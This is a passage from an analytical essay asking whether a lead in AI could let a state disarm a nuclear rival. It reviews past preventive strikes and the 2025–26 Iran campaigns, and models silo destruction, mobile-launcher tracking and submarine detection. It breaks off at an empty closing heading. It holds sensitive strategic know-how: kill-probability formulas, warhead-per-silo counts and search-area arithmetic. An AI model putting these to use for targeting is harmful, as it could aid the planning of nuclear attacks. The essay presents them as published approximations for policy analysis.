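The Americans also came to think that they could live with a Chinese bomb. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that State Department analysts understood it would have "direct military value" in deterring attacks on Chinese territory. But The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) describes a study from the same department which concluded that American superiority would remain so great that "present policies require no change". Secretary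 of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably. In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, preferring to let the test go ahead. China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, though it could have put pressure on Taiwan or widened the fighting in South-East Asia.

### Iraq, North Korea and Syria

In the next three cases, the attacker had one main site to target and could be fairly sure of destroying it. The risk of retaliation varied much more.

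| Case | What the attacker could destroy | What it did not know | Retaliation it feared | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | The Osirak reactor, before Iraq loaded its fuel | How soon Iraq could have built a bomb | Little from Iraq, which was fighting Iran; diplomatic isolation | Struck |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | The Yongbyon reactor and the plant for extracting plutonium | Whether North Korea had already hidden enough plutonium for one or two bombs | Artillery fire on Seoul, then a general war | Held back |
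| Israel and Syria, 2007 | The reactor at Al Kibar | Whether Syria had related facilities elsewhere | Syrian missile attacks | Struck |

North Korea's protection in 1994 came mostly from its artillery and army. American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days. Former president Jimmy Carter arranged a freeze of the Yongbyon programme while officials in Washington were still discussing reinforcements. The freeze collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

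The United States declined to attack Syria's reactor because it had found no other sign of a weapons programme. Israel attacked it alone and said nothing in public, which made it easier for the Syrian government to avoid retaliating. Syria did not rebuild the reactor. But Iraq responded to the Osirak raid by starting a larger and better-hidden programme to enrich uranium, and foreign governments learned its true size only after the 1991 Gulf War. A strike that destroys its target can therefore leave the attacker knowing less about the rival's later nuclear work.

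### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft and missiles hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three uranium-enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran had enriched some of its uranium until 60 per cent of it was the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, close to the roughly 90 per cent normally used in weapons.

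The attackers had two great advantages. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had visited its main sites for years. Even so, nobody had inspected a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

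The agency also does not know what happened to the enriched uranium. Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, and experts quoted in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) think it may still have enough for up to ten bombs after further enrichment. In *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*, the Arms Control Association judges that most of the material is probably intact but out of reach in underground stores. Iran may have made it harder to reach by collapsing tunnels and mining the access points, according to a CNN report relayed in Crissy's *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (2026). Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association told reporters, including Defense One (2026), that Iran may also have moved some centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to an undeclared site.

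The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, in a war that began with the killing of Iran's supreme leader. President Trump gave several aims for the war, including preventing an Iranian bomb, according to WTVQ's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*. Two days before the attack, Iranian negotiators had offered to pause enrichment for several years, stop accumulating enriched uranium gas and accept broad inspections. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* suggests that Trump decided the talks were failing partly because his envoy had misunderstood Iran's position.

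This time the attackers also hit sites linked to weapons design, including the Minzadehei complex in March. Ynet reported that by October, satellite pictures showed Iran clearing rubble and repairing damage there. In July Crissy had described similar work at Taleghan 2, an explosives research site that Israel had already bombed twice.

Iran retaliated against targets in the Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. That was costly for the attackers and their partners, but nothing like the loss of a city. The two governments signed a memorandum on 17 June to end the war, and Axios' *READ* (2026) gives its full text. It has four main provisions on the nuclear programme:

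- Iran reaffirms that it will not acquire or develop nuclear weapons.
- The two sides will agree on what to do with the enriched uranium. At a minimum, Iran will dilute it on site under IAEA supervision.
- They will discuss future enrichment as part of a final deal, which they aim to reach within 60 days.
- Until then, Iran will keep its programme as it is, and the United States will impose no new sanctions.

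These terms left the hardest questions open and came with a promise of sanctions relief and at least $300 billion for reconstruction. Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, writes that the ceasefire broke down about two weeks after it was announced, though the talks continued. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reports that by September the war was escalating again and Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, another nuclear site. In November he said a nuclear deal was unnecessary, while Iranian officials rejected sending the uranium abroad, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026). Murphy adds that the IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

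After two bombing campaigns, the two strongest air forces in the region had wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants but could not account for its most dangerous material. A state trying to disarm a nuclear power would face a harder version of this problem, because a missing warhead could be on a missile. Its task would be easier in one respect, because a warhead trapped behind a collapsed tunnel cannot be fired that day. A disarming strike might only need to bury weapons long enough for the attacker to dictate terms, whereas a strike on a nuclear programme has to set it back for years.

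### What makes a strike more likely?

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tested statistically which circumstances made this more likely. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted such facilities.

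*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, mainly found that states attack when they feel badly threatened. An attack was more likely if the two countries had already been in violent conflict, or if the potential attacker expected its rival to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively once it had them. The paper found no support for the idea that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation holds attackers back. According to FORRT's entry on the paper, other researchers later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same figure for violent conflict. This confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases, which depends on what governments have disclosed.

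Fuhrmann and Kreps studied programmes in states without nuclear weapons, so their finding about retaliation applies only to conventional retaliation. It gives no reason to think that leaders would accept the loss of a city. The finding fits Iran, where the attackers accepted missile fire and a closed strait, better than it fits North Korea in 1994.

### Has superiority ever been enough?

Superiority alone has never led a state to attempt a disarming strike on a nuclear-armed rival. The United States had an enormous advantage over the Soviet Union in the early 1950s and again in 1961, and the Soviet Union had one over China in 1969. In each case the stronger side did not strike, and its advantage shrank as the weaker side built more weapons and hid them better. Some states have attacked nuclear-armed rivals without trying to destroy their whole arsenals. Egypt and Syria invaded territory held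 by Israel in 1973, Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, and in 2025 India hit Pakistani bases and Ukraine hit Russian bombers.

The record only partly supports the first premise of the parity thesis, that a regime's immunity rests on its ability to retaliate. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and their enemies bombed them. But the Soviet Union before 1949 and China before 1964 had none either, and the United States attacked neither. Conventional armies, threatened allies, poor intelligence, political costs and reluctance to start a war helped protect them. A regime that lost its nuclear deterrent would therefore become much easier to attack, but its rivals would not necessarily attack it.

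The sample is too small to support much more than that. It contains about four cases in which a much stronger state considered attacking an armed rival's nuclear forces: the American debate of 1949–54, Berlin in 1961, Cuba in 1962 and the Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969. If leaders in that position would strike half the time, four crises in a row would still pass without a strike one time in 16, so the record cannot rule out even a rate that high. The cases are also not independent, since three of the four involve the United States and the Soviet Union, and two of those involve the same president.

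These cases are also hard to apply to AI because, as far as the records show, no leader ever had good reason to believe that a strike would destroy all of a rival's nuclear capability. Kaysen could not say where the submarines were, and Taylor could promise Kennedy only to destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles. A decisive AI lead is supposed to remove this kind of uncertainty, and no past crisis shows what a leader would do without it.

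## Could AI find and destroy missiles based on land?

In 1961 American planners had not found every Soviet missile, and they could not count on destroying the ones they had found. Missiles have since become so accurate, without much help from AI, that a silo offers little protection against a large nuclear warhead. A lead in AI would make the most difference against mobile launchers, because an attacker has to find them again each time they move.

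### How likely is one warhead to destroy a silo?

A warhead destroys a silo if it explodes within a certain distance, called the lethal radius. This distance grows with the warhead's yield, or explosive power, and shrinks with the silo's hardness, which is the blast pressure it can withstand. Accuracy is usually expressed as circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point inside which half of all warheads land. Analysts have long used these approximations:

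LR = 485 × ∛(Y ÷ H)

P = R × (1 − ½ⁿ), where n = (LR ÷ CEP)²

P is the chance that one warhead destroys the silo, and R is the chance that the missile and warhead work. The lethal radius (LR) and CEP are in metres, the yield (Y) is in kilotons, and the hardness (H) is in pounds per square inch. The lethal radius grows with the cube root of the yield, so halving the CEP helps as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

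In *The New Era of Counterforce*, the political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. They used formulas of this kind to estimate how effective American missiles would be against a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch of pressure, assuming that 80 per cent of missiles work.

| American missile | Chance of destroying the silo, 1985 | Chance in 2017 |
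|---|---|---|
| Land-based (Minuteman III) | 54% | 74% |
| Submarine-launched (Trident, best warhead) | 9% | 80% |

The Minuteman carried the same warhead in both years, but better guidance reportedly cut its CEP from 183 metres to 120. The 335-kiloton warhead has a lethal radius of about 234 metres, so the share of working warheads landing close enough rose from 68 to 93 per cent. Most of the remaining failures are missiles that break down. Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary by the same two researchers, puts the submarine figure at about 90 per cent instead of 80. The formula gives that result if 90 per cent of missiles work.

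### Several warheads for each silo

An attacker can compensate for breakdowns by aiming more than one warhead at each silo. In the past this did not work well, because the first explosion could destroy or deflect the warheads behind it. Lieber and Press explain that a second warhead has to arrive at least three to five seconds after the first to escape the blast. After six to eight seconds, a dust cloud forms that can destroy incoming warheads, and it takes about 20 minutes to settle. An attacker therefore rarely had time for more than two warheads.

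Greater accuracy has largely removed the problem of dust from one warhead shielding a silo from the next. A missile that breaks down on the way raises no dust, and a warhead that lands close enough destroys the silo. The dust protects the silo only when a warhead explodes nearby without destroying it, which is now rare.

Lieber and Press modelled an attack on 200 silos with two warheads aimed at each. With 1985 Minuteman missiles, 42 silos would survive. With modern submarine missiles, 90 per cent reliability and quick replacement of any missile that failed during launch, the expected number of surviving silos would be zero. The United States has fitted its smaller submarine warheads with a fuze that corrects for some aiming errors by changing the height of the explosion. Kristensen, in *Warhead “Super-Fuze” Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force*, writes that the navy added it quietly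 during a programme to extend the warheads' life. With that fuze, two of the smaller warheads per silo would leave one of the 200 silos intact.

Thicker concrete would do little to protect silos. *The Implications of Trident for START III and Beyond* treats a CEP of 100 metres as a conservative figure for the submarine missile. At that accuracy, the formula gives a working 455-kiloton warhead a 99 per cent chance of destroying a silo hardened to 3,000 pounds per square inch, and an 87 per cent chance of destroying one more than three times as hard. If the CEP were 50 metres, as an American admiral's remarks implied, the extra hardness would make almost no difference.

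These results assume that each warhead fails independently of the others, but a design fault in the fuze or a wrong estimate of the silos' hardness would affect every warhead, and a second shot would not fix it. Lieber and Press also acknowledge that their model leaves out the quality of the attacker's intelligence and the possibility that the victim fires its missiles before the warheads land. They present the results as a trend, not a forecast for any particular arsenal.

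Attacking silos also uses up many warheads. Aiming two at each of China's roughly 340 silos, including the empty ones, would take 680. If the United States held back half of its deployed warheads to deter Russia, it would then have about 200 left for China's mobile launchers, ports, airfields and command posts. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* models such an attack and finds that no Chinese silo would survive today, and that only two or three missiles would survive even if China loaded all its silos. But it concludes that the attack would use too many warheads for the United States to risk it.

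### A strike with few deaths

A leader who does not fear retaliation may still be restrained by the fear of killing millions of people. Many of the deaths in a traditional attack on silos would come from fallout, because a large warhead has to explode near the ground to crush a silo, and the fireball sucks up debris. A small weapon can explode high enough to avoid most of the fallout if it is accurate enough to destroy the target from that height.

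Lieber and Press used American government software to compare two nuclear attacks on five hypothetical hardened sites in North Korea. Both attacks had more than a 95 per cent chance of destroying each site. Ten 455-kiloton warheads exploding at ground level would kill millions of people across the Korean peninsula. Twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs exploding in the air would kill about as many Koreans as a conventional operation, as long as the sites were outside cities.

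The low-fatality attack would be hard to repeat against hundreds of silos. By Lieber and Press's figures, the largest weapon that can destroy a silo hardened to 3,000 psi without causing fallout is 0.35 kilotons, and half of such weapons would need to land within about 10 to 15 metres of their target. They expected a guided bomb dropped by aircraft to be that accurate, but aircraft would take hours to reach silos deep inside Russia or China. Ballistic missiles are much faster but not yet as accurate. Missile guidance is therefore one area where AI-assisted engineering could matter, as Pimpale argues. He thinks very small warheads might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands.

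### Mobile launchers as a search problem

A mobile launcher is easy to destroy once an attacker knows where it is. If a satellite detects one on the road and then loses track of it, a launcher travelling at 60 km/h could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after ten minutes, an area of about 310 square kilometres. After an hour, the area is about 11,300 square kilometres.

The table shows how quickly a sighting of a launcher loses its value. It assumes, for illustration, that one large warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometres. The last column divides one area by the other, so it gives a minimum for open ground.

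| Age of the sighting when the warhead lands | Possible area | Warheads needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 sq km | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 79 sq km | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 314 sq km | 4 |
| 24 minutes | 1,810 sq km | 23 |
| 1 hour | 11,310 sq km | 144 |

Roads and terrain would reduce these numbers a lot, since a heavy truck cannot cross a swamp or a steep hillside. The number of warheads needed would still depend heavily on how old the sightings were. If all of China's roughly 130 intercontinental launchers were moving in open country, an attacker would need about 3,000 warheads with sightings 24 minutes old, and 130 with sightings five minutes old.

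The weapon's flight time adds to the age of the sighting. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive, the launcher has ten minutes to drive away, even if a satellite was watching when the missile was fired. The attacker would have to steer the warhead in flight, catch the launcher while it was parked, or have an armed drone overhead. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press, 2016) notes that the launcher's movement matters less for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones, because nuclear weapons can destroy a target that has moved since the last sighting. A conventional bomb may have to hit the target directly.

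All this applies only to launchers that have left their garrisons, so Pimpale thinks an attacker could largely avoid the search by striking without warning in peacetime. The attacker would lose that opportunity once a crisis led the lagging state to send its launchers out.

### Satellites and drones over North Korea

Unlike satellites with ordinary cameras, radar satellites can see through cloud and at night. Newer processing methods let them detect moving vehicles as well as stationary ones. Lieber and Press mapped North Korea's roads and calculated how much of the network various sensors could see.

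A typical radar satellite would make about 2.5 useful passes a day, each with a view of about 90 per cent of North Korea's roads. The United States and its allies had about twenty military radar satellites, and if they pooled them, the gap between passes could be as short as 24 minutes. Four large drones flying outside North Korean airspace could watch 54 per cent of the roads continuously, with mountains blocking much of the rest. Four stealth drones inside the country would cover 84 per cent, and each could reach a suspicious vehicle within five minutes. Together the two groups would cover 97 per cent.

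Tracking a launcher requires more than a view of the road. The stealth drones need another sensor to direct them to the right area, and they have to survive North Korean air defences. Russia is more than 100 times the size of North Korea and China about 80 times, and both have much better air defences. The result suggests that a small, poor nuclear state's launchers may be vulnerable, but it does not transfer easily to a large state.

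### Could satellites follow every launcher?

An attacker would have to track a whole force of launchers for days or weeks before attacking, in all weather. A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) argues that Lieber and Press underestimated how much gaps of tens of minutes between satellite passes would hinder this tracking. Satellite orbits are predictable, so a crew can stay hidden while a satellite is overhead and drive to another hiding place before the next pass. After a few such moves, the attacker has lost the launcher. Lieber and Press had considered this tactic but thought a 24-minute gap left crews little margin for error.

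In his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald simulated satellite constellations and attacks on two kinds of opponent, one roughly equal to the attacker and one weaker. He found that tracking mobile missiles would take 50 or more radar satellites, depending on conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat the system. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), he adds that simple changes in how crews operate are enough to keep mobile missiles safe today.

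CSIS is much less optimistic that China's launchers would survive. Using a model that the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang developed in 2020, it estimates that very few would be left after a surprise attack in peacetime. In the 2030s, even a larger force on high alert might be left with at most 22 launchers and fewer than 30 working warheads. Thirty 425-kiloton warheads would still devastate American cities, although CSIS notes that a future missile shield might be designed to stop an attack of about that size.

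The two analyses differ mainly in how they expect crews to behave. Wu's model assumes that Chinese launchers drive to prepared underground sites, which American intelligence might already have found. MacDonald argues that most research assumes poor habits like this, and that crews could do better. A state's launchers may therefore be vulnerable today but much safer after a few months of better training, without new technology.

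### Which part of the search would AI speed up?

AI's clearest contribution is recognising launchers among other vehicles. Suppose a region contains 100 launchers and 100,000 lorries of similar size. Software that spots 95 per cent of the launchers but mistakes 1 per cent of the lorries for launchers would produce 95 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones. If better software mistook only 0.1 per cent of the lorries, it would produce 100 false alerts, and drones could check nearly all of them.

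AI could also combine weak clues. A short radio transmission, an unusual convoy and a closed road might each mean nothing on its own, but together they could reveal a patrol. Software could rule out roads that a sensor has watched without seeing anything.

If a launcher moved under thick cloud while no radar satellite was overhead, even the best software could only guess where it went. A radar satellite overhead can also miss launchers, because one radar mode detects only moving vehicles and another sees only a small area at a time. Closing these gaps in coverage takes more sensors. If each satellite makes 2.5 useful passes a day over North Korea, evenly spaced, it takes about 115 satellites to cut the gap between passes to five minutes and almost 600 to cut it to one minute.

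If AI cut the cost of radar satellites to a tenth, for example, MacDonald's estimate would fall from a few hundred billion dollars to a few tens of billions, which the United States or China could easily afford. Satellites would then be overhead nearly all the time, so the lagging state's crews would have to hide their launchers from them instead of waiting for them to pass.

### Nets, tunnels and decoys

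Many ways of hiding a launcher are old and cheap. Crews can park it under netting that blurs its radar image or in a tunnel where no satellite can see it, and they can stay off the radio. Driving at 90 km/h instead of 60 more than doubles the area an attacker has to search, because the area grows with the square of the speed. If a state has nine convincing decoys for each launcher, the attacker needs ten times as many weapons or a way to tell the decoys from the launchers.

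A lagging state can also attack the sensors. At night and under cloud, tracking may depend entirely on radar satellites, so jamming them could be enough to make the leading state lose track of the launchers. Russia and China are developing weapons to destroy satellites, but a constellation of hundreds would be much harder to disable than one of twenty, and shooting at satellites would look like the start of a war.

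Lieber and Press reply that each of these measures has a drawback. Crews who stay off the radio are easier to cut off from their commanders. If they avoid coastal roads to escape drones offshore, the attacker has a smaller area to search. Extra guards around a hiding place can give it away. An attacker that knows where a tunnel's entrance is can try to collapse the entrance and trap the launcher inside. The lagging state has to defeat radar, cameras, drones and ground sensors at once, usually with less money than the attacker.

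Edward Geist argues that AI helps deception as well as detection. A state hiding its missiles could train its own image-recognition software to test camouflage, or use AI to plan launcher movements and produce false radio traffic. Researchers have hidden cars from aerial recognition software by putting a printed pattern on the roof. This method would be less useful against a military opponent, because it works best when the hider knows roughly how the software works, and a printed pattern has no effect on radar.

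Some of the attacker's problems may also be computationally intractable, as Geist suspects, meaning that the work needed to solve them exactly grows too fast for any realistic computer. If 20 launchers can each hide in any of 50 shelters, there are about 10³⁴ possible arrangements. An attacker would have to choose where to send its sensors and weapons without knowing where the launchers were, while the launchers kept moving.

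The difficulty of computing a perfect plan is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because an attacker does not need one. Computers often find good approximate answers to problems they cannot solve exactly. If the launchers move independently, software can also track each one separately instead of comparing every arrangement. But better computation cannot turn a good guess into certainty, and an attacker that has to destroy nearly every launcher needs near certainty.

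Pimpale expects the state with better AI to adapt faster than its rival. That could be decisive when the rival builds a new decoy and the leading state needs a new program to recognise it, but the rival may be able to dig another tunnel before the leading state can launch another kind of satellite.

In *The End of MAD?*, Glaser (2025) introduces studies of mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence, and reports that American prospects for limiting damage are "poor and declining". The studies concern competition between major powers. Lieber and Press agree that rich states can protect their forces if they spend enough, so the disagreement is greatest over states such as North Korea.

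### Recent hunts in Iran and Russia

The United States and its allies had little or no confirmed success against Iraq's mobile missile launchers in the 1991 Gulf War. Israel did much better against Iran in June 2025. It had years to prepare, had agents inside the Iranian military's networks, and had smuggled attack drones into the country. According to CSIS, Israel said it had destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force, and prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran fired about 150 missiles in its first two waves but only tens in the next waves.

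Israel's campaign did an impressive job of limiting damage but came nowhere near disarming Iran. By Israel's own count, about two-thirds of the launchers survived, and Iran retaliated again in the 2026 war. Israel could also keep hunting for launchers after Iran began firing, when each launch helped reveal a launcher's position. An attacker facing nuclear missiles would have to find most of them before the first was launched.

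Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers in the same month is weaker evidence about mobile launchers, because the aircraft were parked at known airfields. CSIS cites estimates that the attack damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. The operation took 18 months to plan and used small drones hidden in cargo trucks, so it mainly shows that a state that leaves expensive nuclear forces in the open can lose them to cheap weapons.

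The American armed forces have the same worry about their own conventionally armed launchers. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, writes that the survival of US Army and Marine Corps launchers against China is uncertain, and that interfering with Chinese surveillance may be crucial to protecting them.

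## Could AI make missile submarines findable?

Missile submarines hide in millions of square kilometres of water that radar and radio barely penetrate, whereas mobile launchers hide among other vehicles on roads that satellites can watch. AI could make the search for submarines faster and cheaper, but it can't change the physics of the sea, which provides much of their protection. Submarines are most exposed if their navy keeps only one or two on patrol, or if they patrol in shallow water.

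### Why submarines are hard to find

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs most radio waves, including radar, close to the surface. Light fades within a few hundred metres even in clear water. Sound can travel hundreds of kilometres, but ships, waves and animals make the sea noisy, and a modern submarine moving slowly adds very little to that noise. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew had heard the other submarine.

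Sightings also go out of date. A day after being sighted, a submarine moving at five knots (about 9 km/h) could be anywhere in an area of about 45,000 square nautical miles, roughly the size of England and Wales. Pimpale estimates that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a submarine 3.6 kilometres away. One charge would be enough if it exploded within about 20 minutes of the sighting. Covering every possible position would take at least 7 charges after an hour and almost 3,800 after a day. An attacker therefore has to follow each submarine continuously or find them all again just before striking.

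### How long would a search take?

In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) imagines ten American attack submarines searching 3 million square kilometres of sea for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines. Each attack submarine moves at 10 km/h and detects anything within 10 kilometres, so it searches 200 square kilometres an hour. If the missile submarines stayed still, the attack submarines would find them all in 63 days.

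A moving submarine can slip into water that a hunter has already checked. The chance of finding it is then roughly:

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

Here t is the time spent searching and T is the time needed to cover the area once. After about 180 days, the searcher has a 95 per cent chance of finding one particular submarine, but only a 77 per cent chance of finding all five. After 60 days, the chance of finding all five is about 10 per cent.

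These numbers overstate how well the hunters would do, because Stefanick assumes that they have no false alarms, that nobody attacks them, and that they know which fifth of the area each target is in. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding all five targets within a day, they would need to search almost 300 times faster. Doubling the range of every sonar would only double their search speed.

### What could sensors detect?

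| Method | What it detects | Main physical limit | What AI could improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | Noise from machinery and propellers | Background noise | Picking out faint sounds |
| Active sonar | Echoes of a sound pulse | The pulse reveals the searcher | Interpreting echoes |
| Magnetic sensors | Distortion of the Earth's magnetic field | The signal falls with the cube of distance | Filtering out noise; cheaper drones to carry sensors |
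| Radar satellites | Traces of a wake on the surface | Deep, slow boats leave almost no trace | Telling wakes from waves; cheaper satellites |
| Laser satellites | Light reflected from the hull | Cloud, ice, depth and murky water | Interpreting reflections; cheaper satellites |

Passive sonar only listens, so it does not reveal the searcher. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, the 250-kilometre-wide main exit from the East China Sea to the Pacific. It estimated that an American seabed array there could hear a slow submarine from 5 to 63 kilometres away, while an array towed by a ship could do so from only 1 to 6 kilometres. Conditions also vary widely, and in the deep South China Sea background noise can differ a hundredfold between winter and summer.

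AI can help extract faint sounds from this noise. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually. More sensitive software also tends to raise more false alarms. Tracking programs join successive contacts into a path, and with enough false contacts they produce paths for submarines that do not exist. Stefanick notes that tracking can fail beyond a certain density of false alarms, however much computing power is available.

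Active sonar can find a silent submarine, and Pimpale puts the range of low-frequency systems at 50 to 100 kilometres. But the submarine can hear the pulse from much further away and leave. Active sonar is more useful to a state guarding its own waters, because that state has less need to hide.

Magnetic detection normally works at about a kilometre, and doubling the range takes a sensor eight times as sensitive. Some developers claim that quantum sensors can reach 6 kilometres. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) cites a report that Chinese researchers had tested a quantum magnetic sensor on a drone. If the 6-kilometre claim is right, a drone flying at 200 km/h could search 2,400 square kilometres an hour. About 240 drones kept constantly in the air could then find all five of Stefanick's submarines within a day with 95 per cent confidence. A rich state could probably afford that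 many, especially if AI made them cheaper. But the drones would have to survive over defended waters, and such sensitive instruments would be easier to fool with decoys.

A submarine's wake can spread upwards and alter the surface enough for radar to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union studied this for decades, starting in the 1970s. In a Chinese simulation cited by Stefanick, the chance of detection fell sharply when the submarine was deep or slow, or when the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually both deep and slow. Pimpale is more hopeful because a large constellation of radar satellites could monitor the sea almost continuously, and the United States plans to begin launching one in 2028. Such coverage would provide more chances to detect a wake, but it would not make a deep submarine's wake any stronger.

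Laser light can reveal even a stationary submarine. Pimpale puts the current depth limit at about 200 metres and says China is working towards 500. Stefanick calculates that a satellite moving at 7 kilometres a second would need a laser of roughly 2 kilowatts, firing about 2,000 pulses a second, to hit a submarine three times as it passed overhead. That would cover only one thin line of sea, and scanning a strip 10 kilometres wide, with lines 100 metres apart, would take a hundred such lasers.

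Cloud is a further problem, because an attacker needs clear sky over every submarine at once. It can wait for good weather, as Pimpale points out, but cloud covers the Taiwan Strait between 50 and nearly 80 per cent of the time. If five submarines each had a 50 per cent chance of clear sky, independently of the others, all five would be visible about one day in 32. If each had a 20 per cent chance, all five would be visible about one day in 3,000.

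Pimpale also considers detecting neutrinos, particles that stream out of a submarine's reactor and pass through almost anything. Most would also pass through a detector, which is why one existing detector uses 50,000 tons of water. A recent experiment detected reactor neutrinos with only 3 kilograms of material, but the much more sensitive device Pimpale hopes for would rely partly on quantum effects that may prove impossible to use.

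### Could drones follow a submarine?

Underwater drones could keep track of submarines that other sensors had found. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that AI could eventually coordinate swarms of drones to locate and trail missile submarines. AI would help most with autonomy, since a drone far from base has to cope with currents, fishing nets and decoys without instructions from an operator.

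Energy is harder to improve with software. A Chinese study estimated that a large drone with a hydrogen-oxygen power system could travel 2,780 kilometres at five knots, which would take about 12 days. In 2025 China was testing two larger designs, each about 40 metres long, in the South China Sea. Horowitz gives their range as 18,500 kilometres, so at five knots they could travel for almost three months, long enough for a whole patrol. But diesel engines are noisy, and Stefanick expects a drone with a quiet nuclear reactor to cost almost as much as an attack submarine.

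Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance. To work out the distance, a single drone has to manoeuvre more sharply than its target while staying quiet. A group of drones could compare directions, but they would have to communicate, and the submarine might hear them. Horowitz thinks that even AI is unlikely to make the ocean transparent, because communicating under water is difficult.

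Drones with less endurance could work in relays. Stefanick assumes that one drone could call another up to 10 kilometres away, which he considers generous. Covering a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres would then take about 100,000 drones, spaced 10 kilometres apart. If each drone cost $10 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the fleet would cost $1 trillion. The United States or China could afford it if AI cut the price to a tenth. But each call could still warn the submarine, which could then lead its pursuers past its own side's warships or seabed sensors.

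### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

The United States once had the kind of advantage that Pimpale expects an AI lead to create. In the late 1960s Soviet submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to cross the Atlantic to threaten American cities. Most sailed through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. IUSSCAA's *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS* describes the crossing as their most vulnerable time. The submarines travelled at 12 to 14 knots and took 11 to 13 days to reach their patrol areas.

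SOSUS, an American network of seabed microphones, listened for Soviet submarines. Deep in the ocean, changes in temperature and pressure bend sound back towards a middle layer, where it can travel for hundreds of miles. The network gave only a rough position, so attack submarines and aircraft finished the search. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes attack submarines following some Soviet boats for an entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with boats they were following.

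The Soviet Union later built longer-range missiles and kept most of its missile submarines in defended home waters called bastions. The United States adapted by towing microphones behind ships, tapping undersea cables and sending attack submarines into the bastions. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

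American planners were slow to understand the Soviet strategy. Ford and Rosenberg (2005), in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*, explain that many had assumed Soviet admirals would fight for control of the sea lanes, as American ones would. Analysts had suggested in the 1970s that the Soviet navy would mainly protect its missile submarines, but it took several more years and secret sources close to the Soviet leadership to convince the intelligence agencies. The Soviet Union took even longer to make its submarines quiet. Its first truly quiet nuclear submarines entered service in the mid-1980s, more than 15 years after the United States had begun trailing their predecessors.

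A submarine fleet can therefore be vulnerable for years without outside experts knowing. During the Cold War the physicist Richard Garwin called it "inconceivable" that a navy could secretly follow a whole fleet for long. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any given time. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises their research but expects critics to object to how often they describe American capabilities with words such as "likely" and "could have". The tracking depended on noisy Soviet submarines, and Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China.

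### Would a lead in AI be enough?

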